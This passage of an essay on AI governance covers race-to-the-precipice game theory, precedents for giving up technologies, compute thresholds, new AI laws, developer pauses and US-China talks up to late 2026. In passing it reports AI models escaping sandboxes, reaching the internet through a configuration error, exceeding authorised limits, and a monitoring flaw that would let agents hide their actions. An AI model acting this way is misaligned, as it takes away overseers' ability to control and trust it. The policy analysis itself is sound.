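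But the inspectors would need technology close to what the treaty was supposed to control, so they might arrive too late. Shulman and Armstrong also suggested that if early AI gave some powers a decisive advantage, those powers could enforce safety rules on everyone else. That might slow the later stages of AI development but would make the early stages more competitive, since every government would want to be the enforcer.

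Sotala and Yampolskiy contrast Shulman's view with that of Mark Gubrud, a physicist who had written about AGI and nanotechnology in 1997. Gubrud thought automation could make countries more self-reliant and international cooperation considerably harder. A country whose machines can make everything it needs has little to fear from trade sanctions. But a country would become that independent only after extensive automation, and a treaty to prevent AGI would have to come earlier, while most countries still bought their advanced chips abroad. Gubrud's argument is therefore a better reason to doubt that a treaty would last than to doubt that states could make one.

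### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned the intuition about haste into mathematics. Several teams race to build the first AI, and three quantities matter:

- Capability (*c*) is a team's skill at building AI, a random number between 0 and µ. A high µ means that skill matters much more than taking risks.
- Safety (*s*) is the level of precaution a team chooses, from 0 to 1. If the team wins, *s* is also the probability that its AI works safely.
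- Enmity (*e*) is how much a team minds a rival's success, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster).

The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. A safe AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it and 1 − *e* to each of the others. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

Suppose there are two teams, µ and *e* are both 1, and neither team knows either team's capability. Both start with the same level of safety, *s*. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01. Each extra win is worth *s*, because the team would otherwise get nothing, so the gain is 0.01 × *s*. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and those wins are now slightly more dangerous, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.01 × ½. A team therefore benefits from cutting safety as long as *s* is above ½. Both teams end up at ½, and the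 chance of disaster is 50 per cent.

For two teams without information, the general result is *s* = µ/2*e*, up to a maximum of 1. If enmity falls to 0.5, both teams choose complete safety. The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster for two teams when µ is 1:

| What each team knows | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% |
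| Both teams' capabilities | 67% | 42% |

More competitors usually raise the chance of disaster. If a third team joins and nobody knows anyone's capability, the chance rises to 67 per cent at full enmity and 33 per cent at half enmity.

Knowledge about capabilities is dangerous because it helps teams judge when a risk is worth taking. A team that knows only its own capability will cut safety to stay in the race if that capability is low. If everyone's capability is public, the leader cuts safety when the second team is close behind. Treaty inspectors who published each country's progress without enforcing safety could therefore make the race more dangerous. Shulman's inspectors would avoid this problem because they report only violations.

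Armstrong and colleagues mentioned agreements only in passing, as something teams might consider once they trusted one another more. But a simple extension of their model suggests that both teams have a reason to want an agreement. In the example with full enmity and no information, each team can expect a payoff of 0.25, because it wins half the time and half of those wins are safe. If both teams adopted complete safety, each could expect 0.5.

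The teams would still be tempted to cheat, though only slightly. If one team keeps its promise, the other does best by cutting its safety to about 0.82, which raises its expected payoff from 0.5 to about 0.54. If inspectors shut down any project they catch cheating, leaving the cheat with nothing, they need to catch only about 8 per cent of cheats to make honesty the better choice. The temptation is much greater when skill matters less. If µ is 0.25, cheating raises the payoff to about 0.79, and inspectors must catch about 37 per cent. These figures are illustrative and assume that the inspectors act before the AI is finished, but they show that even imperfect inspection can change what a rational government would do.

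The LessWrong discussion that quoted Miller suggested other ways out of the dilemma. States that meet the same choice repeatedly can reward cooperation and punish cheating, and an international body could make side payments to those that comply. Two governments might also find it easier to agree than many private developers would. Repetition could work well while AI advances in small steps, but the last step may happen only once, and nobody could punish the winner afterward. Center on Long-Term Risk's *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*, the essay that started the discussion, points out that if neither Americans nor Chinese cared which government won, which corresponds to zero enmity in the model, they would have no reason to race.

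The model does not test whether relinquishment would work, because no team in it can decline to race. Every game ends with a team building an AI, and the payoffs include no value for the world as it was before. A government that is fairly content with the present and thinks disaster is likely might prefer that nobody build an AGI, as long as it was confident that the others felt the same way.

### Technologies that people gave up

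The historical argument began with examples of successful restraint. Bill McKibben offered five, and Sotala and Yampolskiy had an answer to each:

| What people gave up | Sotala and Yampolskiy's answer | What the example still supports |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese seafaring, 1400s | China now has a navy | A government can end an advanced programme for a long time |
| Japanese firearms, 1600s | Japan fought in the Second World War | Restraint can extend to weapons |
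| DDT in Western countries | It has reasonable alternatives | Governments can end most uses of a valuable product |
| CFCs, the gases that damage the ozone layer | They have reasonable alternatives | A restriction can become global |
| Genetically modified crops in some Western countries | The United States grows them widely | Rich countries can forgo a useful technology that an ally uses |

The answers about China and Japan show that restraint ended only after centuries. Japan's rulers had restricted guns without abolishing them, while the country was at peace and largely closed to foreigners. Their policy became dangerous when American warships arrived in 1853. Japan's case supports Miller's worry about rivals much better than the claim that restraint never works, since Japan kept its restrictions until a stronger power threatened it.

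The answer about alternatives is stronger. Manufacturers could replace CFCs in refrigerators, but Sotala and Yampolskiy thought AGI probably had no substitute. Whether it has one depends on what people want from it. Narrow AI systems might provide many of the same medicines and services, as Drexler later argued in making the case for separate AI services. But a government that wanted AGI in order to dominate the world would find them a poor substitute. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a 2025 talk about a proposed treaty, still cites the CFC agreement as a precedent, but claims only that governments have done such things "to some extent".

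No restraint still in force could pass Sotala and Yampolskiy's test of lasting "for good", because it might end later. A temporary restraint could also be enough. If researchers needed thirty years to make AGI safe, a restriction that lasted forty would give them enough time, even if it then collapsed. Japan's restriction lasted several times longer than thirty years.

But none of McKibben's examples was a general technology with as many uses as AGI would have. Steam power, electricity and computers were comparably general, and they spread almost everywhere. However, nobody made a serious worldwide attempt to stop them, so their spread doesn't show that such an attempt would fail. People may rarely try because a technology that is useful for nearly everything has supporters in nearly every industry. That is a good reason to expect restraint to be difficult, but it doesn't show that restraint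 is impossible.

Later writers looked for better precedents. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that people often hold back technologies with large apparent benefits. Her examples included nuclear power, human cloning, genetic modification of people, and a vaccine against streptococcus, which American regulators kept out of human trials from the 1970s to the 2000s. Human genetic modification is especially relevant because a country that enhanced its citizens might gain an advantage over others. Few scientists have attempted it, and China imprisoned one who edited the genes of embryos that became babies.

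These cases show that valuable technologies can stay undeveloped for decades without a worldwide ban, through some mixture of national rules, public disapproval and professional custom. Grace was looking for examples of restraint, so the cases are not a representative sample, and some of the technologies were also expensive or unreliable. None promised its first owner the sudden military advantage that Miller and Shulman expected from AGI. The cases are strong evidence against the claim that competition always defeats caution, but weaker evidence against the claim that it would do so for AGI.

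### Would the research move abroad?

James Hughes argued that outlawing a technology only makes it move to other countries. That depends on how many countries will accept the technology and how easily people can take their work with them. Richard Seed, the physicist who threatened to take human cloning abroad, never produced a clone. AI researchers would find moving easier, because they could bring their programs and rent computers almost anywhere.

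A national ban would probably stop some AGI research even if much of it moved abroad. Suppose a country with half the world's AGI research bans it, and 60 per cent of that research reappears elsewhere. The world would still have 80 per cent of the original effort. If AGI would otherwise have taken twenty years, and progress is proportional to effort, it would now take twenty-five. The extra five years might help safety researchers, but the ban would also leave AGI research to countries that might be less careful. Hughes was right that a national ban could backfire, but it would do so only if the harm from less careful research outweighed the benefit of the extra time.

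Hughes also thought biological weapons were a bad precedent, because no country gave up peaceful biotechnology such as vaccine research, and nobody should want one to. With AGI, he saw no clear line between safe and dangerous research. Lamberth and Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) clarifies his point by distinguishing agreements that try to prevent access to the technology behind a weapon, such as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, from those that ban the weapon but leave the technology available. The Biological Weapons Convention is of the second kind, which would not be enough for AGI if developing the technology were itself dangerous.

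So the nuclear treaty is the better comparison, and a more encouraging one than Hughes's objection suggests. It lets countries run civilian reactors under inspection, although the same technology can help them make a bomb. A few countries have built nuclear weapons anyway, but far more have not. Partial success is worth less for AGI, because one dangerous project might cause a catastrophe, while the world has so far survived nine nuclear powers.

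The Soviet Union signed the biological weapons treaty and then ran a huge secret weapons programme for years. This is good evidence that a government may break a promise that nobody can check. It is much weaker evidence about treaties with inspections, since this treaty had none.

### Is every possible technology inevitable?

Bostrom stated the idea of inevitability most carefully in *The Future of Humanity* (2009), as the technological completion conjecture. It holds that unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. By this reasoning, if AGI is physically possible and important enough, someone will build it as long as research continues.

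The conjecture is plausible over a very long period, because each generation can attempt what the last one failed or refused to do. But it applies only if the relevant research continues, so using it to prove that people could not end that research is circular. Chalmers also allowed for restraint when he wrote of "motivational defeaters", reasons why people might choose not to create a rapidly self-improving AI even if they could.

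The conjecture also gives no date. Suppose a restriction on AGI has a 1 per cent chance of failing each year. It would have about a 74 per cent chance of lasting thirty years, a 37 per cent chance of lasting a hundred, and less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting five hundred. Somebody would almost certainly build an AGI eventually, but the restriction would probably give safety researchers thirty years to work.

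In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that it matters when people develop a technology, who develops it and in what circumstances, and that policy can affect all of these. He could therefore accept the technological completion conjecture and still support differential development. If AGI is inevitable, that is an argument against trying to relinquish it permanently, but not against delaying it until people know how to make it safe.

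### Drawing a line before it is too late

Goertzel and Pitt doubted that lawmakers could ban AGI, because they saw no clear line between it and narrow AI. They were probably right about the line, but laws often set a threshold on a continuous range. Uranium, for instance, can contain any proportion of the isotope used in bombs, and international inspectors call it "highly enriched" from 20 per cent. Its properties don't change suddenly at that figure, but the threshold is useful because inspectors can measure the proportion and because uranium becomes more dangerous as the proportion rises.

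In 2012 nobody had an equivalent measurement for AGI, which was a harder problem. Lawmakers could have limited the speed of chips, as Berglas proposed, but a limit low enough to be safe would have stopped a great deal of harmless computing, and a higher one might have missed the dangerous project. A vague boundary makes such mistakes more common, so a ban is harder to justify. Whether it is still justified depends on how great the danger is and how much officials can learn as they go. Goertzel and Pitt showed that a good definition was missing, but this does not establish that regulation was impossible.

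They argued that a treaty prompted by an "AGI Sputnik" would come too late, though they thought a ban might still be possible if progress unexpectedly stalled afterward. The original Sputnik gives this argument some support, since the Soviet Union launched it in October 1957 and the main treaty on outer space followed only in January 1967.

Other negotiations have gone much faster. Scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer in May 1985, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol about twenty-eight months later, in September 1987, building on a framework convention from March 1985. If an AGI Sputnik came five years before AGI, governments could agree on a treaty in time if they moved as quickly as they did on ozone, but not if they took as long as they did on the space treaty. An AGI agreement would be harder to reach than one on refrigerants, but governments could shorten the negotiations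 by preparing institutions and inspection methods beforehand.

The change from public indifference to an uncontrollable race could also be gradual. Evidence of danger might accumulate over several years, and governments could begin with research and reporting requirements before they were ready for a ban. Goertzel and Pitt assumed the change would be sudden but gave no strong reason to expect this.

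Their timing argument is also hard to reconcile with their hope that an early start would keep AGI progress slow. Diplomats would have time to negotiate if progress stayed slow after the Sputnik moment. If it became too fast for diplomats, researchers would also have much less time to correct their mistakes, which would strengthen the case for some restriction before that point.

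## How do the early verdicts compare with AI regulation since 2023?

Goertzel and Pitt expected governments to ignore AGI until some achievement made it obvious to everyone. ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in November 2022, came close to being that achievement. Thirty-two months later, rules for the most capable AI models took effect in the European Union. California, New York and Illinois have passed their own laws, and in 2026 AI became a subject at summits between the American and Chinese presidents.

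By December 2026, enough evidence existed to test six claims that recur in the early literature. Most were right about one part of AI development and wrong about another.

| Early claim | Where it holds | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| People can build AI in a garage | Running, altering and copying a finished model | Training a leading model |
| Nobody can verify compliance | Small projects, and the purpose of a computation | The number and location of advanced chips |
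| The law cannot define AGI | The new laws do not define it | They use computing power as a substitute |
| States will not regulate | Western laws require no licence to train a model | The European Union and three American states have binding rules |
| Developers will not pause | Pauses were short, and one company weakened its promise | OpenAI stopped training twice and shelved a release |
| Rivals will not cooperate | No agreement limits the development of AI | The United States and China have begun to discuss its risks |

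### Garages and data centres

McGinnis wrote in 2010 that people could do AI research in a garage and that the institutions already doing it were "no richer than colleges". He thought bans were certain to fail, "at least under current technology and current geopolitics". The technology changed around 2012, when researchers found that neural networks, which learn from examples, improved greatly when trained on powerful graphics chips. Companies have since built ever larger networks, and training a leading one now costs far more than most colleges could afford.

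Suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a figure European law uses. A chip such as Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, might perform about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. One chip would need almost 800 years to train the model, and finishing in three months would take roughly 3,200 chips.

Sotala and Yampolskiy doubted that a cutting-edge project could stay hidden, because such work usually requires large investments. They were generalising from other advanced research and did not predict that the money would be spent on chips. Even so, their doubt has held up better than McGinnis's scenario of AI development in a garage or Miller's of twenty engineers working undetected.

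The need for so many chips gave regulators something to control. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, made the fullest case for "compute governance", which means regulating AI through the hardware that trains and runs it. They thought hardware suitable for four reasons:

- It is detectable. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that uses a great deal of electricity. Only about 140 data centres in the 100-megawatt class existed in 2023.
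- It is excludable. Whoever holds a chip can shut a user out, if necessary by unplugging it, and two people cannot use the same capacity at once.
- It is quantifiable. Officials can count chips and measure their speed, their memory and how fast they exchange data.
- Few firms make it. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the best AI chips with machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and Nvidia has more than 90 per cent of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips.

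Ideas and data are much harder to control. Anyone who downloads a paper can easily copy it, and in the 1970s the American government tried and failed to restrict a new method of encryption. Governments also have no good measure of researchers' talent, and civil liberties rightly limit how they may control it.

Branwen had already noticed that chip factories were few and conspicuous, but he was asking how to slow chip improvement for everyone. Sastry and colleagues wanted governments to supervise only industrial users and leave small-scale computing alone. Their proposal avoids most of the harm Berglas's plan would have done to ordinary computer owners.

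McGinnis was right about what can be done in a garage if the work is altering a leading system that somebody else has made, though not if it is making one. A single copy of a finished model runs on comparatively little hardware, and people can often compress it or change its behaviour cheaply. The researchers who removed a model's safeguards for about $200 could have done so in a garage.

### What inspectors can check

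An inspector who finds a data centre still has to establish what its chips are doing, because the same chips can train a forbidden model or answer customers' questions. Verifying this requires more than satellite images and electricity records.

Sastry and colleagues described several ways to close the gap. Cloud companies could report customers who rent enough computing power to train a large model. An international registry could record who owns each advanced chip. Manufacturers could limit how fast chips communicate, so buyers could not link thousands of them into one training system. The hardware might also require approval from several parties before carrying out a very large training run.

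The registry and the reports mostly require good record-keeping. The other measures depend partly on technology that is not ready, and Sastry and colleagues conceded that some ideas still needed fundamental research. Closer monitoring could also expose commercial secrets and private data. Several contributors to the paper worked at OpenAI, and the group disagreed about which measures would be desirable, so the paper is better evidence that these methods are possible than that governments should adopt them.

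A 2026 review at OpenAI gives some idea of what outsiders can learn when a company gives them access. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), two organisations that evaluate AI safety, METR and Redwood Research, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system. AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) could have used one weakness to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had repaired every fault affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the repairs.

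The reviewers found important faults that outsiders could not have seen, which is evidence against the claim that inspection is useless. But they came by invitation and had only the company's word that the faults were fixed. Treaty inspectors would need a right to return, even to places where the owner did not want them. No treaty yet gives foreign inspectors that right over AI data centres, so the hardest part of McGinnis's objection remains untested.

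### A number in place of a definition

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, avoided the problem of defining AGI. The Act covers "general-purpose" models, roughly those that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. It presumes that such a model is capable enough to pose a "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP).

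Like the 20 per cent line for uranium, the threshold can be measured, so a company can calculate before it starts training whether the rule will apply. If its model crosses the threshold, the company must notify the European Commission within two weeks, but it may argue that the model does not pose a systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk, or change the threshold as technology advances. Wilson's treaty would similarly have made developers rebut a finding by experts, but the process under the Act starts with a calculation and does not have to wait for experts to agree.

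California's law uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. President Biden had used the same figure in an October 2023 executive order that required companies to report large training runs. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, which shows that a workable definition does not guarantee that a rule will last.

Computing power measures the work that goes into a model, which is only a rough guide to what the model can do. Governor Gavin Newsom of California raised this objection when he vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, warning that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as large ones. Sastry and colleagues accepted that their approach would miss some specialised military systems. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, said in Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) that individuals and criminal groups can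 easily buy or even make some autonomous weapons. A rule for enormous data centres would not affect those weapons.

### Efficiency, open models and rented chips

The main weakness of a fixed threshold is that researchers keep finding ways to get the same results with less computing power. If efficiency improves by a factor *g* each year, the computing power needed for a given capability falls tenfold in log 10 ÷ log *g* years. The table applies this formula to two rates of improvement.

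| Fall in computing power needed | Threefold improvement a year | Sixfold improvement a year |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 2.1 years | 1.3 years |
| Hundredfold | 4.2 years | 2.6 years |
| Thousandfold | 6.3 years | 3.9 years |

A thousandfold fall would reduce the 3,200 chips in the earlier example to about three, few enough to fit in McGinnis's garage. A capability that required 10²⁵ operations when the AI Act entered into force in August 2024 would need about 8 × 10²³ by December 2026 at the slower rate and 1.5 × 10²³ at the faster one, both well below the legal threshold.

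The slower rate is close to a 2024 estimate by researchers at Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks trends in AI. They found that the computing power needed for a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months, equivalent to a 2.8-fold improvement a year. Their plausible range for the halving time was wide, from five to fourteen months. Progress on one measure of language may also differ from progress on the abilities that worry regulators.

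Officials could keep lowering the threshold to catch the same capability, but a lower threshold would also cover more harmless models and eventually reach university laboratories and small companies. Some newer models also improve their answers by doing more computing when someone asks a question, which a threshold on training does not count.

The leading companies also benefit from better methods, so the first model with a new and dangerous ability will probably still come from a very large training run. Regulators can therefore use a threshold to learn about the newest systems a few years before small groups catch up. That may be long enough to repair vulnerable software or prepare a vaccine, but it would be enough for AGI only if researchers learned how to make it safe in that time.

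Publishing a model removes even that delay. Some companies, including Meta and the Chinese firm DeepSeek, have released models with "open weights". The weights are the numbers that a model acquires during training, and anyone who has them can run the model without repeating that expensive process. Nobody can recall the copies. Stealing a private model's weights and posting them online would have the same effect.

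Sastry and colleagues argued that governments must regulate the development of the most powerful models as well as their use. Controlling the product is enough in most industries, but officials could not find every copy of a model. A model might also do harm inside the company that built it, before its release.

Governments have already used control over chips for another purpose, to keep an advantage over a rival. The United States restricts sales of the best AI chips to China. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, the most advanced Nvidia chip Chinese companies could buy under licence in November 2026 was the H200, a second-tier product. But Chinese firms could still rent computing power from data centres in other countries.

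The American government tried to close this route on 16 November. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the new rule requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States. The need for such a rule qualifies Sastry and colleagues' point about excludability. A chip's owner can deny a customer access, but a government must first persuade or compel the owner to do so.

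Export controls may also weaken the leverage they depend on. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said China was ordering few H200s because it was trying to build its own chip industry, though he thought that industry was probably many years behind. If China succeeds, a few American, Dutch and Taiwanese companies will no longer control the chip supply. An agreement to limit AI through chips would then need Chinese manufacturers to cooperate too. Sastry and colleagues listed such "decoupling" among the risks of compute governance, and it resembles Gubrud's earlier concern that self-reliant countries would have less reason to cooperate.

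### Licences, disclosure and audits

The threshold decides which models a law covers, but not what their developers must do. The strictest of the well-known proposals came from Markus Anderljung and colleagues in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They were concerned with "frontier" models, general models capable enough that they might seriously endanger public safety. Such models could develop abilities that nobody expected, misuse was hard to prevent after release, and copies could spread quickly. The proposal had three parts:

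1. Governments, companies and outside experts would develop safety standards. Developers would test for dangerous abilities before release, let outsiders check the results, and keep watching the model afterwards.
2. Developers would register and report their work, so that regulators knew what was coming.
3. An authority would enforce the standards. For the riskiest models it might require a licence to release a model, or even to train one.

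Posner's review board would have had a similar power over dangerous science. Anderljung and colleagues would have used such power more sparingly, because they recognised that licensing could slow useful innovation and strengthen the leading companies.

A licensing rule makes a developer wait for official approval. A disclosure rule lets the developer go ahead once it has reported what it is doing. In an audit, an outsider checks whether a company has followed the rules but usually has no power to stop it. These differences matter most when a company and a regulator disagree about a risk that neither can measure, because the project has to wait under a licensing rule but can continue under a disclosure rule.

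European law requires more than disclosure, but it does not require a licence, so a company can release a model without the Commission's prior approval. Developers of models above the threshold must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and require it to restrict or withdraw a model.

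California's law of September 2025 relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish their plans for dealing with catastrophic risk and follow them, publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and report serious safety incidents to the state. The law also protects employees who report dangers. It defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage, a far lower threshold than the survey's ten million deaths. The heaviest duties apply to companies with annual revenues above $500 million, so the largest fine for a violation, $1 million, is at most 0.2 per cent of their annual revenue.

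New York passed a similar law, which takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois has also passed legislation. None of the three states requires a company to obtain a licence before training a model. China comes closer, because since 2023 many public chatbots there have needed a security assessment and official registration. But those rules mostly cover what a chatbot may say, and they were not a response to fears about AGI.

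In September 2026 the White House announced an accord in which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. An auditor's findings could still embarrass a company into changing what it does, but a company that considered its auditor too strict could leave the accord.

The prediction that states would not regulate AI was wrong, though it was reasonable for about a decade. Goertzel and Pitt expected AI's economic value and vague boundaries to defeat any regulation based on speculative long-term risks, but Europe and California have now regulated AI partly because of such risks. Sotala and Yampolskiy's narrower prediction, that rules on applications would probably not extend to basic research, has held up much better. The AI Act exempts models developed solely for scientific research and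 does not apply to military systems.

This gap became important in 2026 because the best-known accidents happened inside companies. A licence to release a model would not have helped when a system escaped during training or testing, but a licence to train it might have, if officials had known which safeguards to demand. California's law does require large developers to report on catastrophic risks from the models they use internally.

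### Did developers pause?

The early writers mostly assumed that a company in a race would not stop voluntarily. OpenAI stopped voluntarily twice in 2026. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment where the company tested it.

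A second pause followed in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents found unknown software faults, escaped from sandboxes and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the faults and resumed training on 1 October.

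OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits during internal tests. This is stronger evidence of restraint than the pauses, because holding back a finished product loses a company sales as well as time.

These events disprove the claim that competition always prevents a pause, but they do not show that a company would accept a long one. OpenAI stopped for 11 days in September to repair specific faults. If it had a three-month lead over its nearest rival, the pause would have used up about an eighth of that lead. The proposed moratoriums would last years, and no company would keep its lead that long unless its rivals stopped too. OpenAI also acted after its models had escaped, so the pauses were a response to evidence of danger rather than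 a precaution against unproven danger.

Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, moved in the other direction. It had promised to pause development if its safeguards became inadequate. In February 2026 it rewrote that policy, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Similarly, in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team that is not safely ahead has a reason to cut precautions. Anthropic's policy now makes safety depend partly on the state of the race, but it may still be worth more than a stricter promise that the company would have broken.

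Many people inside the industry want governments to remove this dilemma. Berliner Zeitung's opinion article *Wettlauf zur Superintelligenz* (2026) describes "Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 statement that asks the American government to work with other states on tools that could slow AI development if necessary. By early August, 1,376 employees of the largest AI companies had signed it. The article argues that no company or country can stop alone, so a pause would be possible only if it were compulsory and verifiable for everyone.

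The statement partly answers the worry in the 2013 survey that developers would resent regulation. The signatories were self-selected, and they asked for the ability to slow down later, which is easier to support than slowing down now. But a regulator would have at least some people inside the laboratories who were willing to cooperate. California's protection for employees also makes it safer for them to report violations, as Joy wanted.

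### Agreements between rivals

The United States and China have taken a few steps towards the cooperation that Shulman thought possible. In September 2026, the two presidents agreed to create a channel for discussing AI safety, as reported in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They met again on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Xi Jinping called on both countries to guard against the risks of AI and keep it under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

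Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. It is also unclear how either country could check that the other is complying, since an officer in a command room can't be seen from abroad and is easy to fake. Each government probably wants to keep control of its own weapons anyway, so it gives up little by making the promise.

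Neither country has agreed to develop AI more slowly. Bessent said the military understanding was unrelated to their competition, and the United States tightened its chip controls three days before the summit. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes chips and export controls as continuing sources of friction. Trump also said his government opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in every field.

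Joint talks could still help in an emergency. If an AI system in one country attacked computers in the other, a call explaining that it was an accident might prevent retaliation. That would reduce the danger from misunderstandings like those in Miller's stories, but not the incentive to race.

Negotiations on autonomous weapons were less successful. More than 120 countries met in Geneva in November 2026, and nearly 100 wanted binding rules quickly. But decisions required unanimity, and the United States, Israel and Russia were among those opposed. Mother Jones reported that the countries agreed only to spend two more years on proposals that might not be binding.

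The majority voting that Wilson proposed can keep one minor country from blocking progress, but it can't bind a major one that is willing to leave. The nearly 100 countries would have easily outvoted the others, which included some of the largest producers of the weapons. If those producers had then refused to take part, the rules would have bound mainly countries that already wanted them.

Smaller countries may also have influence through access to their markets. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr for countries such as India, Japan and Brazil to act together with members of the European Union. These countries would admit AI products only if the developers had tested them before release and accepted independent audits. More than 30 political leaders have endorsed greater coordination and an international AI agency.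 LaForge and Orr want a common programme ready for a summit in Geneva in June 2027.

Unlike Wilson's treaty, this plan would put pressure on countries outside the agreement. Companies that need foreign customers would have a strong reason to comply, but military laboratories and companies that keep their most powerful models for their own use would not.

Calls to go further than safety rules became common in 2026. In *Statement*, Anthony Aguirre (2026) of the Future of Life Institute welcomed world leaders' appeals for coordination at the United Nations in September but added that the situation required practical solutions. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urged governments to act without waiting for another warning. In November, about a hundred people protested outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters, according to Head Topics' *Manifestations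 Stop The AI Race*. They wanted a treaty between the United States and China modelled on the 1968 nuclear non-proliferation treaty, and the organisers announced rallies in about twenty cities.

The idea also reached Congress. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) describes legislation that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a cabinet-level department to police the industry. Sotala and Yampolskiy had considered relinquishment unworkable, and the bill does not show that a ban would work. But legislators now have a proposed permanent ban to debate and amend, which they did not have in 2013.

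Miotti had earlier helped to write *A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan that would prohibit superintelligence for twenty years while governments built institutions to control it. This is closer to the temporary halt that the survey never clearly assessed. It also fits the evidence on efficiency better than a permanent ban does, because it would not require keeping an ever cheaper technology out of reach forever. But at the rates in the table, officials would still have to tighten the limits repeatedly during those twenty years.

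The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Sotala once worked, published a detailed draft treaty in November 2025. The agreement, led by the United States and China, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor smaller ones down to 10²². Owners would have to place any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips under supervision. Inspectors would therefore look for hardware first, as Sastry and colleagues recommended, and would not have to recognise AGI by reading code.

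Sixteen such chips could perform about 2 × 10²³ operations in a year, or one-fiftieth of the European threshold. If efficiency improved threefold a year, an unsupervised cluster of that size could match a present-day run of 10²⁵ operations after about three and a half years, or after just over two years if it improved sixfold. The draft therefore also restricts research that would make AI training more efficient. That might preserve the limit for longer, but officials would again have to predict which discoveries would advance AI, which McGinnis thought impossible.
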